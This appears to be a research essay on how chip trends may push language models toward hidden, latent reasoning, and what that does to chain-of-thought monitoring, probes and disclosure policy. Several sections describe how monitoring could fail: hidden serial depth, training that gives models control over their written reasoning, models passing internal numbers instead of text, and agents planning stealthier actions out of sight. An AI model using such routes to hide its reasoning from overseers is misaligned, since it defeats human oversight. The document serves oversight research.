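Backpropagation needs an exact description of the calculation it is correcting, which such a device can't provide. Hinton therefore proposed training each layer to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. On small problems, this method was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalise quite as well.

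Mortal computation would undermine more alignment methods than any change of layout, because models could not be copied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method for translating a model's activations needs two copies of the model, which an auditor could not make. Researchers could not save the original model to compare it with a later version. Engineers could still attach probes, but would probably have to train new ones for every device. Safety training would also have to happen on each device, and tests on one device would be weak evidence about another.

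A device could pass on what it had learned by having another device imitate its answers. The second device would then behave much like the first in the situations it had practised, but it might reach its answers differently, so studying its internals would not be a substitute for studying the first device's.

This is unlikely to happen soon in leading language models, because their developers spread the cost of training by running the same weights on thousands of chips, and mortal hardware would prevent that. It is more plausible in small, low-power devices.

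| Method | What it needs from the architecture | Hardware trend that threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| Probes and steering | Access to activations that carry a signal in a consistent form | Looping to save memory, especially with a variable number of loops; chips that don't expose activations |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations that break down into a reusable set of features | Matrix memories that replace large caches |
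| Circuit tracing | Known and reasonably short routes for information | Recurrence, looping and compressed caches |
| Translating activations into text | Hidden states close enough to language, and copies of the model | Hidden feedback that avoids rereading weights for extra tokens; analogue devices |
| Human or AI feedback | Adjustable weights and varied answers | Fixed-weight chips; purely hidden reasoning, which offers less variety |
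| Training on written principles | Adjustable weights and the ability to learn from text | Fixed-weight chips; analogue devices that each need separate training |
| Behavioural tests | The same behaviour in testing and in use | Adjustable loops, lasting hidden memory and differences between analogue devices |

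## How far ahead can hardware predict the next architecture?

Hardware can predict some properties of future models, such as smaller caches, a few years ahead. It is a much worse guide to which design will have those properties. One way to check this is with a backtest, which means making a forecast from what people could have known in a past year and comparing it with what happened.

### 1985, 2005 and 2015

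| Year | What the hardware suggested | Design an observer would probably have named | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | AI programs would run on many processors at once | Logic programs on parallel machines | Expert systems declined, and SVMs on ordinary computers led for much of the 1990s and 2000s |
| 2005 | Graphics chips would favour methods that do a lot of arithmetic on little data | Kernel methods, with neural networks as an outside bet | Neural networks took over from 2012 |
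| 2015 | Language models would process all of a text at once during training | Convolutional networks | The transformer appeared in 2017 |

In 1985 sales of Lisp machines were rising, and Japan was developing parallel computers for logic. An observer could reasonably have expected parallel hardware to extend symbolic AI's lead. The same trend also supported a bet on neural networks. *Parallel Models of Associative Memory*, a series of essays from the early 1980s cited by Hooker, argued that neural networks would need massive parallelism. Both bets were too early. According to Hooker, ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so most researchers could wait for faster ones.

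In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues chose neural networks over SVMs for a hardware reason, that they suited a graphics chip better, seven years before neural networks came to dominate. But the first speed-ups were small, and SVMs soon ran on graphics chips too. Nobody could have predicted from the chips that learned features would matter so much, or that somebody would collect millions of labelled photographs.

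Someone who bet on kernel methods in 2005 would have been right about one ingredient of today's models. *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* explains that attention is a form of kernel smoothing, an older technique that averages known values and gives more weight to those from similar examples. But the essay also notes that a large and able group worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like a modern language model.

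In 2015, recurrent translators left much of the graphics chip idle, so it was natural to predict a translator that handled every position at once. Convolutional networks already processed images this way, so they were the obvious candidate. A convolutional translator beat Google's recurrent one in 2017, but the transformer beat both that year.

Hardware-based forecasts of a broad property came true within ten years in two of three cases, but the most likely guess at the winning design was wrong in all three. Even this test is generous to the forecasts, because anyone who writes a backtest already knows which facts turned out to matter.

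### Neuromorphic chips and scattered zeros

An observer in 2015 would also have read about neuromorphic chips, which imitate brain cells. Their units communicate in brief pulses and do little work between pulses, and their memory sits beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. In principle, this is an excellent solution to the memory bottleneck. Hooker notes that the brain runs more than 85 billion neurons on about as much power as an electric shaver.

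Engineers have worked on neuromorphic chips since the 1980s, but the chips have not displaced GPUs in training or running leading language models. One difficulty is that they signal with pulses, which are either on or off, while backpropagation needs outputs that vary smoothly. Another difficulty is funding. In 2020 Hooker listed neuromorphic chips among the directions that would struggle to get it because they had no immediate commercial use, and that forecast has held up well.

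Another of her forecasts has been less accurate. Researchers can often set many of a network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy, but the zeros are scattered, and chips built for regular matrices can't easily skip them. Hooker thought the next few generations of chips or software would probably fix this. She made the same forecast for storing different weights at different precisions, and chips have moved a long way toward supporting that. But the sparsity that has spread most widely is the regular kind. Developers changed the method to suit the chip by using mixtures of experts, which skip whole sub-networks and leave large, ordinary matrices to multiply.

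### The Frankle–Rush wager

The best-known explicit forecast about architectures is a bet between two researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks at the start of 2027, and Rush bet against it. Rush put the code for the bet's website, *transformers-bet*, online in March 2022. *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on Manifold, reproduces the wording of the bet.

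Rush took that side partly because of S4, an early state-space model whose descendants include Mamba. But in *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022), an interview held seven months after the website appeared, Rush already expected to lose. Rush said that developers of very large models have to plan several years ahead, collect the computing power and build the systems, so they avoid major changes even if a better design exists. Chip makers also build the transformer into hardware because it works, which Rush said makes it harder to explore anything else. Rush described the wager as being as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

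The forecasting site Metaculus has asked almost the same question since May 2024.

| Forecast for 1 January 2027 | Date of odds | Chance that transformers still lead |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 13 forecasters | 20 October 2024 | 72% |
| Metaculus, 16 forecasters | 22 February 2025 | 90% |
| Metaculus, 19 forecasters | 22 November 2025 | 98% |
| Manifold | 17 August 2025 | 56% |
| Manifold | 19 April 2026 | 64% |

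Some of the rise on Metaculus happened because less time was left. If the risk of an upset had stayed the same each month, 72% in October 2024 would have become about 85% by November 2025. The forecast rose to 98%, so forecasters had also become more confident in transformers. One Manifold trader sold a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning.

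With less than a month left, Frankle looks almost certain to win. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* lists a dozen notable open models from late 2024 onwards, all transformers. The leading companies don't publish their designs in full, but reports describe OpenAI's Astra as a looped transformer.

### What counts as "transformer-like"

Doubt about the wording may partly explain the gap between the two sites. Traders on Manifold asked whether hybrids and mixtures of experts would count. One reported that Rush said a mixture of experts counts as long as the experts are transformers. Rush told Potts it was unclear whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count.

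Other markets use different tests. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* accepted a successor only if it differed from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. In December 2025, a few weeks before it closed, traders put the chance that transformers would still be state of the art at 97%. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* allows recurrent connections, memory layers and capsule networks, provided the core still uses self-attention. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention, including linear attention, to be the main way information moves between tokens.

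These definitions give different answers for some designs, and none of them tracks how much reasoning a model can hide.

| Design | Self-attention at the core? | Attention moves most information between tokens? | Effect on hidden depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that runs all its layers twice | Yes | Yes | Doubles it |
| Hybrid with five Mamba layers per attention layer | Yes | No, unless Mamba counts as linear attention | Moderate increase |
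| Transformer that feeds its hidden state forward with each token | Yes | Probably | Makes it grow with the length of the answer |

Frankle could therefore beat Rush even if language models change in the way that matters most for monitoring, and even though descendants of S4 now make up most of the layers in some hybrids. In their survey, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) ask a narrower question about when and where pure-attention transformers may be surpassed. Hybrids have already surpassed them in some tests.

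The longer-range odds are weak evidence because they come from markets with few traders. In October 2025, the market on the end of 2027 had ten traders and gave transformer-like models a 63% chance. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* had six traders and implied an 85% chance for transformers.

### How much notice a chip gives

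Hooker's 2020 estimate that a new chip costs $30–80 million is probably too low for today's most advanced chips. But her estimate that a chip takes two to three years to develop and is then used for at least three still gives a rough timetable. A chip that engineers start designing in December 2026 will reach customers around 2029, and its owners will want to keep using it until at least 2032.

Most of the chips that will run models in the next two years are already on sale or in development, so a forecaster can look up their bandwidth and memory. Beyond about 2029, the forecaster has to guess what chip makers will choose to build. Hardware based on new materials takes even longer to develop, 10 to 20 years by an estimate Hooker cites. A new chip factory is also expensive, at around $7 billion in 2017.

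Forecasts based on chips are also partly self-fulfilling, through the loop that Rush described. If transformers still lead in 2031, one reason will be that chip makers in 2026 expected them to and designed chips for them.

This feedback may produce more than one dominant architecture. In the 2026 Sequoia interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that DeepSeek shaped its experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and that TPUs run them poorly. He also thinks that OpenAI's sparser models and Anthropic's denser ones are leading the two companies towards different hardware. If so, a forecaster needs to know which chips each developer has ordered, and a forecast for one company may be wrong for another.

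### Can AI-written code weaken the lock-in?

Part of the lock-in comes from software, because unusual designs lack the tuned chip routines, called kernels, that standard designs have. Few researchers can write good kernels, but AI agents might make them easy to write.

The early results are promising. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that Google's AlphaEvolve made one kernel used in Gemini 23% faster, which cut the model's training time by 1%. (The kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time.) Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* describes agents that rewrite and combine the kernels a model uses to produce each token. On an Nvidia B200, the agents' code ran a small Llama model at 2,118 tokens per second, 28% faster than the company's hand-written version, which ran at 1,649.

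Both projects worked on conventional models, so they also helped the incumbent. But well-tuned code has little room to improve. If the Llama test used 16-bit weights and served one user, the chip's memory bandwidth would limit it to about 3,200 tokens per second, and the agents' code had already reached two-thirds of that. An untuned design might be running at a tenth of its limit, so agents that brought every design close to its limit would help unusual designs most. The agents could not raise the limit, so a design that rereads too much memory or has too many steps in sequence would still be slow.

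Running a model for customers takes much more than kernels, and agents are weaker at the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how well the company's own agents perform research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the lower figure as failing 75% of the time. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI counted tasks that agents completed without human help, and some of the others may have been completed with it.

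This weakness matters for new architectures because even if an agent writes an excellent kernel for an unfamiliar layer, the model still needs mature serving code. Immature serving code was one reason MiniMax gave up its first hybrid.

The 25% success rate may soon be out of date. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI's estimate of unaided success rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Agents can also try again when a program can test their code. Five independent attempts at 25% each would succeed at least once 76% of the time, but real attempts are not independent because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard task.

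AI-written code has probably made unusual designs cheaper to try in the laboratory, but it has not yet made them cheap to serve to millions of people. More convincing evidence would be an experiment in which agents wrote all the software for an unfamiliar architecture and that architecture then matched a tuned transformer in speed and reliability.

### Making a forecast

A forecaster can use the following procedure.

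1. Choose a developer and a date, and find out which chips that developer will be using then.
2. Calculate what limits those chips on the developer's main work: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, memory capacity or the links between chips.
3. Name the property that would relieve the limit, such as a smaller cache.
4. List the designs that have this property, starting with small changes to the current one, and reserve some probability for a design nobody has invented yet.
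5. Remove designs that are clearly less accurate at the same cost, hard to train or poorly supported by software.
6. State the forecast as something measurable. An example is that most leading open models released in late 2027 will need less than 70 KB of cache per token, the figure for DeepSeek-V3.

The leading approach to AI has changed roughly three times since about 1960, from symbolic AI to kernel methods, then to neural networks, and then, within neural networks, from recurrent designs to transformers. If such changes arrive at random, about once every 22 years, the chance that transformers lose their lead is 4% within one year, 13% within three years and 37% within ten.

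The ten-year figure should probably be higher now, because research is speeding up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, according to The Rundown AI. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. At that pace, three years would bring almost six years' worth of new designs, while chips might still take two to three years to develop. OpenAI's researchers said that its coding agent also helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. However, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence. According to Dubach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has bet that researchers will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM.

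The percentages below are rough judgements based on the backtest, the base rate and the chip timetable. Three historical cases are too few to calibrate them properly.

| Years ahead | Transformer-like models still lead | A broad property forecast from hardware comes true | The forecaster names the particular design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 85% | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 55% | Under 10% |

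## Can developers keep a safer architecture when a cheaper one exists?

Forecasts based on hardware assume that developers will choose whichever design gives them the most for their money. Developers could instead pay extra for a model that is easier to monitor. Whether they do depends on how much extra it costs and whether their competitors pay too.

### The monitorability tax

The best evidence on the cost comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The company's researchers built 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can determine what a model is doing and why. In one type, they change something in the model's situation and check whether the monitor can identify why the model's behaviour changed. The score is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged, so a monitor that flags everything scores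 zero.

The researchers then trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold. They gave each model reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, then ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for a long time could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. The larger models were deeper and wider, so they could do more computation between written tokens.

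OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation that longer reasoning takes at inference and a small loss of ability. A developer with spare computation could use it to let a large model reason for longer, or to run a smaller model that gives slightly worse answers but is much easier to monitor.

OpenAI gives no figure for the tax in its announcement. It also warns that its researchers trained each model only once, that the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, and that they ignored how long users would have to wait. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) mentions a 20% compute overhead for OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems, but that figure doesn't include the tax for choosing a model that is easier to monitor.

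### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, and one with 14 billion 8-bit weights needs 15,000 tokens to solve it equally well. The key-value cache takes 0.16 MB per token in the large model and 0.08 MB in the small one. Memory usually limits decoding, so bytes read per answer are a reasonable guide to cost.

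| Situation | Large model, bytes read per answer | Small model, bytes read per answer | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user at a time | 140 TB | 219 TB | 1.6 |
| 100 users at a time | 1.7 TB | 11.1 TB | 6.5 |
| 100 users, caches a tenth of the size | 1.4 TB | 3.0 TB | 2.1 |

The weights account for almost all the memory traffic when there is one user, but the caches matter much more when there are a hundred. Long reasoning makes the small model's caches large, so the tax rises steeply when an operator serves many people at once and falls if the caches shrink. DeepSeek and others compressed their caches to save memory, which also makes readable reasoning cheaper.

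A technique called Prefix Sliding would reduce the cost further. The model keeps the prompt and its last several thousand reasoning tokens and discards many of those in between. Kahn lists it among the methods that can destroy part of a chain of thought. But the model writes those tokens before discarding them, so a monitor could read and store them first.

OpenAI compared large and small models of the same general kind, but didn't compare ordinary transformers with models that reason in hidden states. Wang and colleagues' work gives a rough estimate of how much more computation a developer would need to avoid hidden reasoning. On school maths, an ordinary transformer needed about twice the training computation to come close to their small full-bandwidth transformer. If the savings Kahn reports for looping were real, avoiding it would take two to ten times as much computation, but the published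 experiments don't support those savings.

### Proposals for disclosure and a common standard

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until interpretability can offer similar insight. Until then, it considers the harm to monitoring a "significant con" of latent reasoning. A developer might, for example, reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but makes its reasoning much harder to read.

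Latent reasoning appeals to developers because it may be cheaper or better, a case that the phrase "all else equal" leaves out. The brief also says that other considerations may override its recommendations. Winter (2026) is firmer in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing on legal grounds that AI that cannot be monitored undermines accountability and that capability must not come at the expense of scrutiny.

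Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the first report about Astra's design, calls for companies to regularly report the range of opaque serial depth across their leading models, including prototypes that only their own staff use. An outside evaluator would verify the figures but might not need to see the designs. The evaluator could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. A company could also express each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, which would reveal little about how it built its own models.

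Redwood suggests another measure that doesn't require architectural detail. A company would test what its models can do without writing out their reasoning, and compare how much a new method improves this silent ability with the improvement in overall ability. If silent ability rose much faster than past experience would predict, the new method would probably be moving reasoning out of the text. Redwood also wants companies to publish what evidence they would require before adopting a design that allows much more hidden reasoning, and roughly how much of their research effort goes into such designs.

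Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, wants an industry-wide standard. Kahn quotes him urging OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead the work, and saying that it needs "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the groundwork. It released most of the datasets from OpenAI's evaluation suite and the code for calculating its score, so other companies can run the same tests.

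### What the EU code requires

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) have already agreed to report on the architecture of their most powerful models. For each one, they give the EU's AI Office a high-level description of the architecture and how it differs from their other models. This requirement is in the code's safety chapter, which CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, says applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

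The report must also cover material changes in the risks. The code's examples include new architectures that make models much more efficient or capable, and chains of thought that have become harder for people to read. The developer must describe the techniques it plans to use over the next six months and the conditions that would invalidate its case for the model's safety. A company whose case relies on reading the chain of thought would presumably have to list losing that ability as one of those conditions.

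| | Redwood's proposal | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models, including internal ones, at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier | Powerful models that a signatory places on the EU market |
| Who sees the evidence | Outside experts in full, and the public with redactions | The AI Office, in confidence |
| Measure of hidden reasoning | Opaque serial depth, or ability without written reasoning | None |
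| Timing | About every six months | Normally by release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |

The code sets no limit on hidden reasoning. A developer can report that its model's reasoning has become less legible and still release the model if it judges the risks acceptable. The code is also voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has had the power to enforce for these models since August 2026. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to TNW.

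A report made at release may come too late to affect the architecture, which the developer chose long before. Redwood includes internal prototypes partly because a design is easier to abandon early in research. The EU requires developers to describe the next six months of development, which gives some warning, but only at a high level.

### Competitors, trade secrets and depth limits

If only one company pays the monitorability tax, it has higher costs than its rivals, while much of the safety benefit goes to everyone else. When Pachocki defended Astra, Kokotajlo replied that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. A common standard would spread the cost only among the companies that followed it.

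Besides cost, developers have another reason to adopt hidden reasoning. Kahn notes that it makes it harder for a rival to distil a model, which means training a smaller one on its outputs. But a developer can get much of that protection by hiding the reasoning text from customers while its own monitors still read it. The Frontier Model Forum's brief deliberately doesn't recommend publishing internal chains of thought, because publication would give developers a reason to tidy them up.

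Trade secrets are an obstacle to public disclosure. Redwood concedes that its plan would involve sharing some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies this. The EU's approach reduces the problem because confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the AI Office. But this approach leaves out independent researchers, whose tests supplied much of the evidence about Astra's silent reasoning.

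Disclosure could also affect what competitors do. TNW quotes Pachocki as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Companies that wrongly believe a leading rival has given up readable reasoning may give it up too. Verified figures would help prevent that mistake, but competitors would also learn from them when a company really had found a profitable way to hide more reasoning.

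A limit on opaque serial depth might restrict the wrong thing. The measure overstates the hidden reasoning in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sheffield and colleagues add that it can miss a change in how models communicate. If models that already have great hidden depth exchanged internal numbers instead of text, the measured depth might hardly change, although people could no longer read the messages. A shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs might also inherit some of its dangers while staying within the limit.

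*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* instead draws the line at recurrence in internal numbers, because an ordinary reasoning model has to start each new round of computation from written text. A ban is harder to erode than a numerical limit, which companies can raise a little with each generation. But the rule seems too broad, because it would forbid a looped model while allowing an ordinary one of equal depth and, taken literally, would also forbid hybrids with recurrent layers.

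### Losing readable reasoning without changing the architecture

If Pachocki is right that monitoring will get harder whatever the architecture, a company could pay to keep an ordinary transformer and still lose much of its ability to monitor the model.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-authored, largely supports this. It found that models which predict text better after pretraining can reason more without writing, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over its chain of thought. But it also found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, so architecture is one of several causes.

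These findings are less reassuring than OpenAI's 2025 results, in which two large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability. The two don't strictly conflict, because a model may be able to control its chain of thought without using that ability to mislead anyone.

Mistakes in training are another risk. OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models, which could teach a model to write reasoning that earns a good grade. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but expects that enough pressure of this kind would cause one.

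Some of this damage can be repaired. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output, and needs no monitor or labelled examples. It improved monitorability in three test models whose chains of thought had deteriorated after compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. None of those causes was architectural, so a developer who wants readable reasoning needs suitable training as well as a suitable architecture.

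### Three research strategies

Alignment researchers can work on the systems that exist, develop methods that assume little about architecture, or try to influence which architecture developers build.

In a 2016 essay on "prosaic" AI alignment, Paul Christiano argued for working on existing systems. He thought people might build human-level AI by scaling up known techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In that case, researchers could already experiment on simpler versions of the systems that would matter. The essay appeared before the transformer, but some of the methods developed through this kind of work could be used with the new architecture. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used human judgements to train programs that played video games and controlled simulated robots, and developers later applied the same approach to transformer language models.

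If hardware favours latent reasoning, alignment researchers will lose the current methods that depend most on written reasoning. Many of their other tools should still work, because the most likely designs are modified transformers that still have a residual stream. Researchers can also reduce the risk that their work won't carry over by studying open looped models such as Huginn and Ouro now, alongside other systems.

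Some safety methods assume little about architecture, such as limiting what an agent may do, checking its actions and testing its behaviour. They would still work after a move to latent reasoning and would become more important. But they leave out a lot of information that chains of thought provide. In OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, monitoring only actions and outputs was much less effective than monitoring chains of thought in almost every setting. Hidden reasoning could also make actions harder to judge because, as Redwood points out, an agent that can reason freely out of sight can plan stealthier actions.

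Trying to influence which architecture developers choose makes most sense while the safer one is at only a small disadvantage. The published gains from latent reasoning are still modest, and there is little sign yet of chips designed around it. If companies build their software and hardware for hidden reasoning, going back will become more expensive. But a failed attempt to influence the architecture may leave little of use, whereas a better monitor or test remains useful even if only some companies adopt it.

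One option short of a ban is to study hybrids that use some latent computation but keep part of the reasoning visible, as Korbak and colleagues suggest. Researchers can also make written reasoning cheaper to run, which developers want anyway. Smaller caches and faster memory both help, though they may make hidden reasoning cheaper too. Speculative decoding, which checks several guessed tokens at once, favors text more specifically, because a model that feeds its hidden state forward would have to check the tokens one at a time or accept an approximation.
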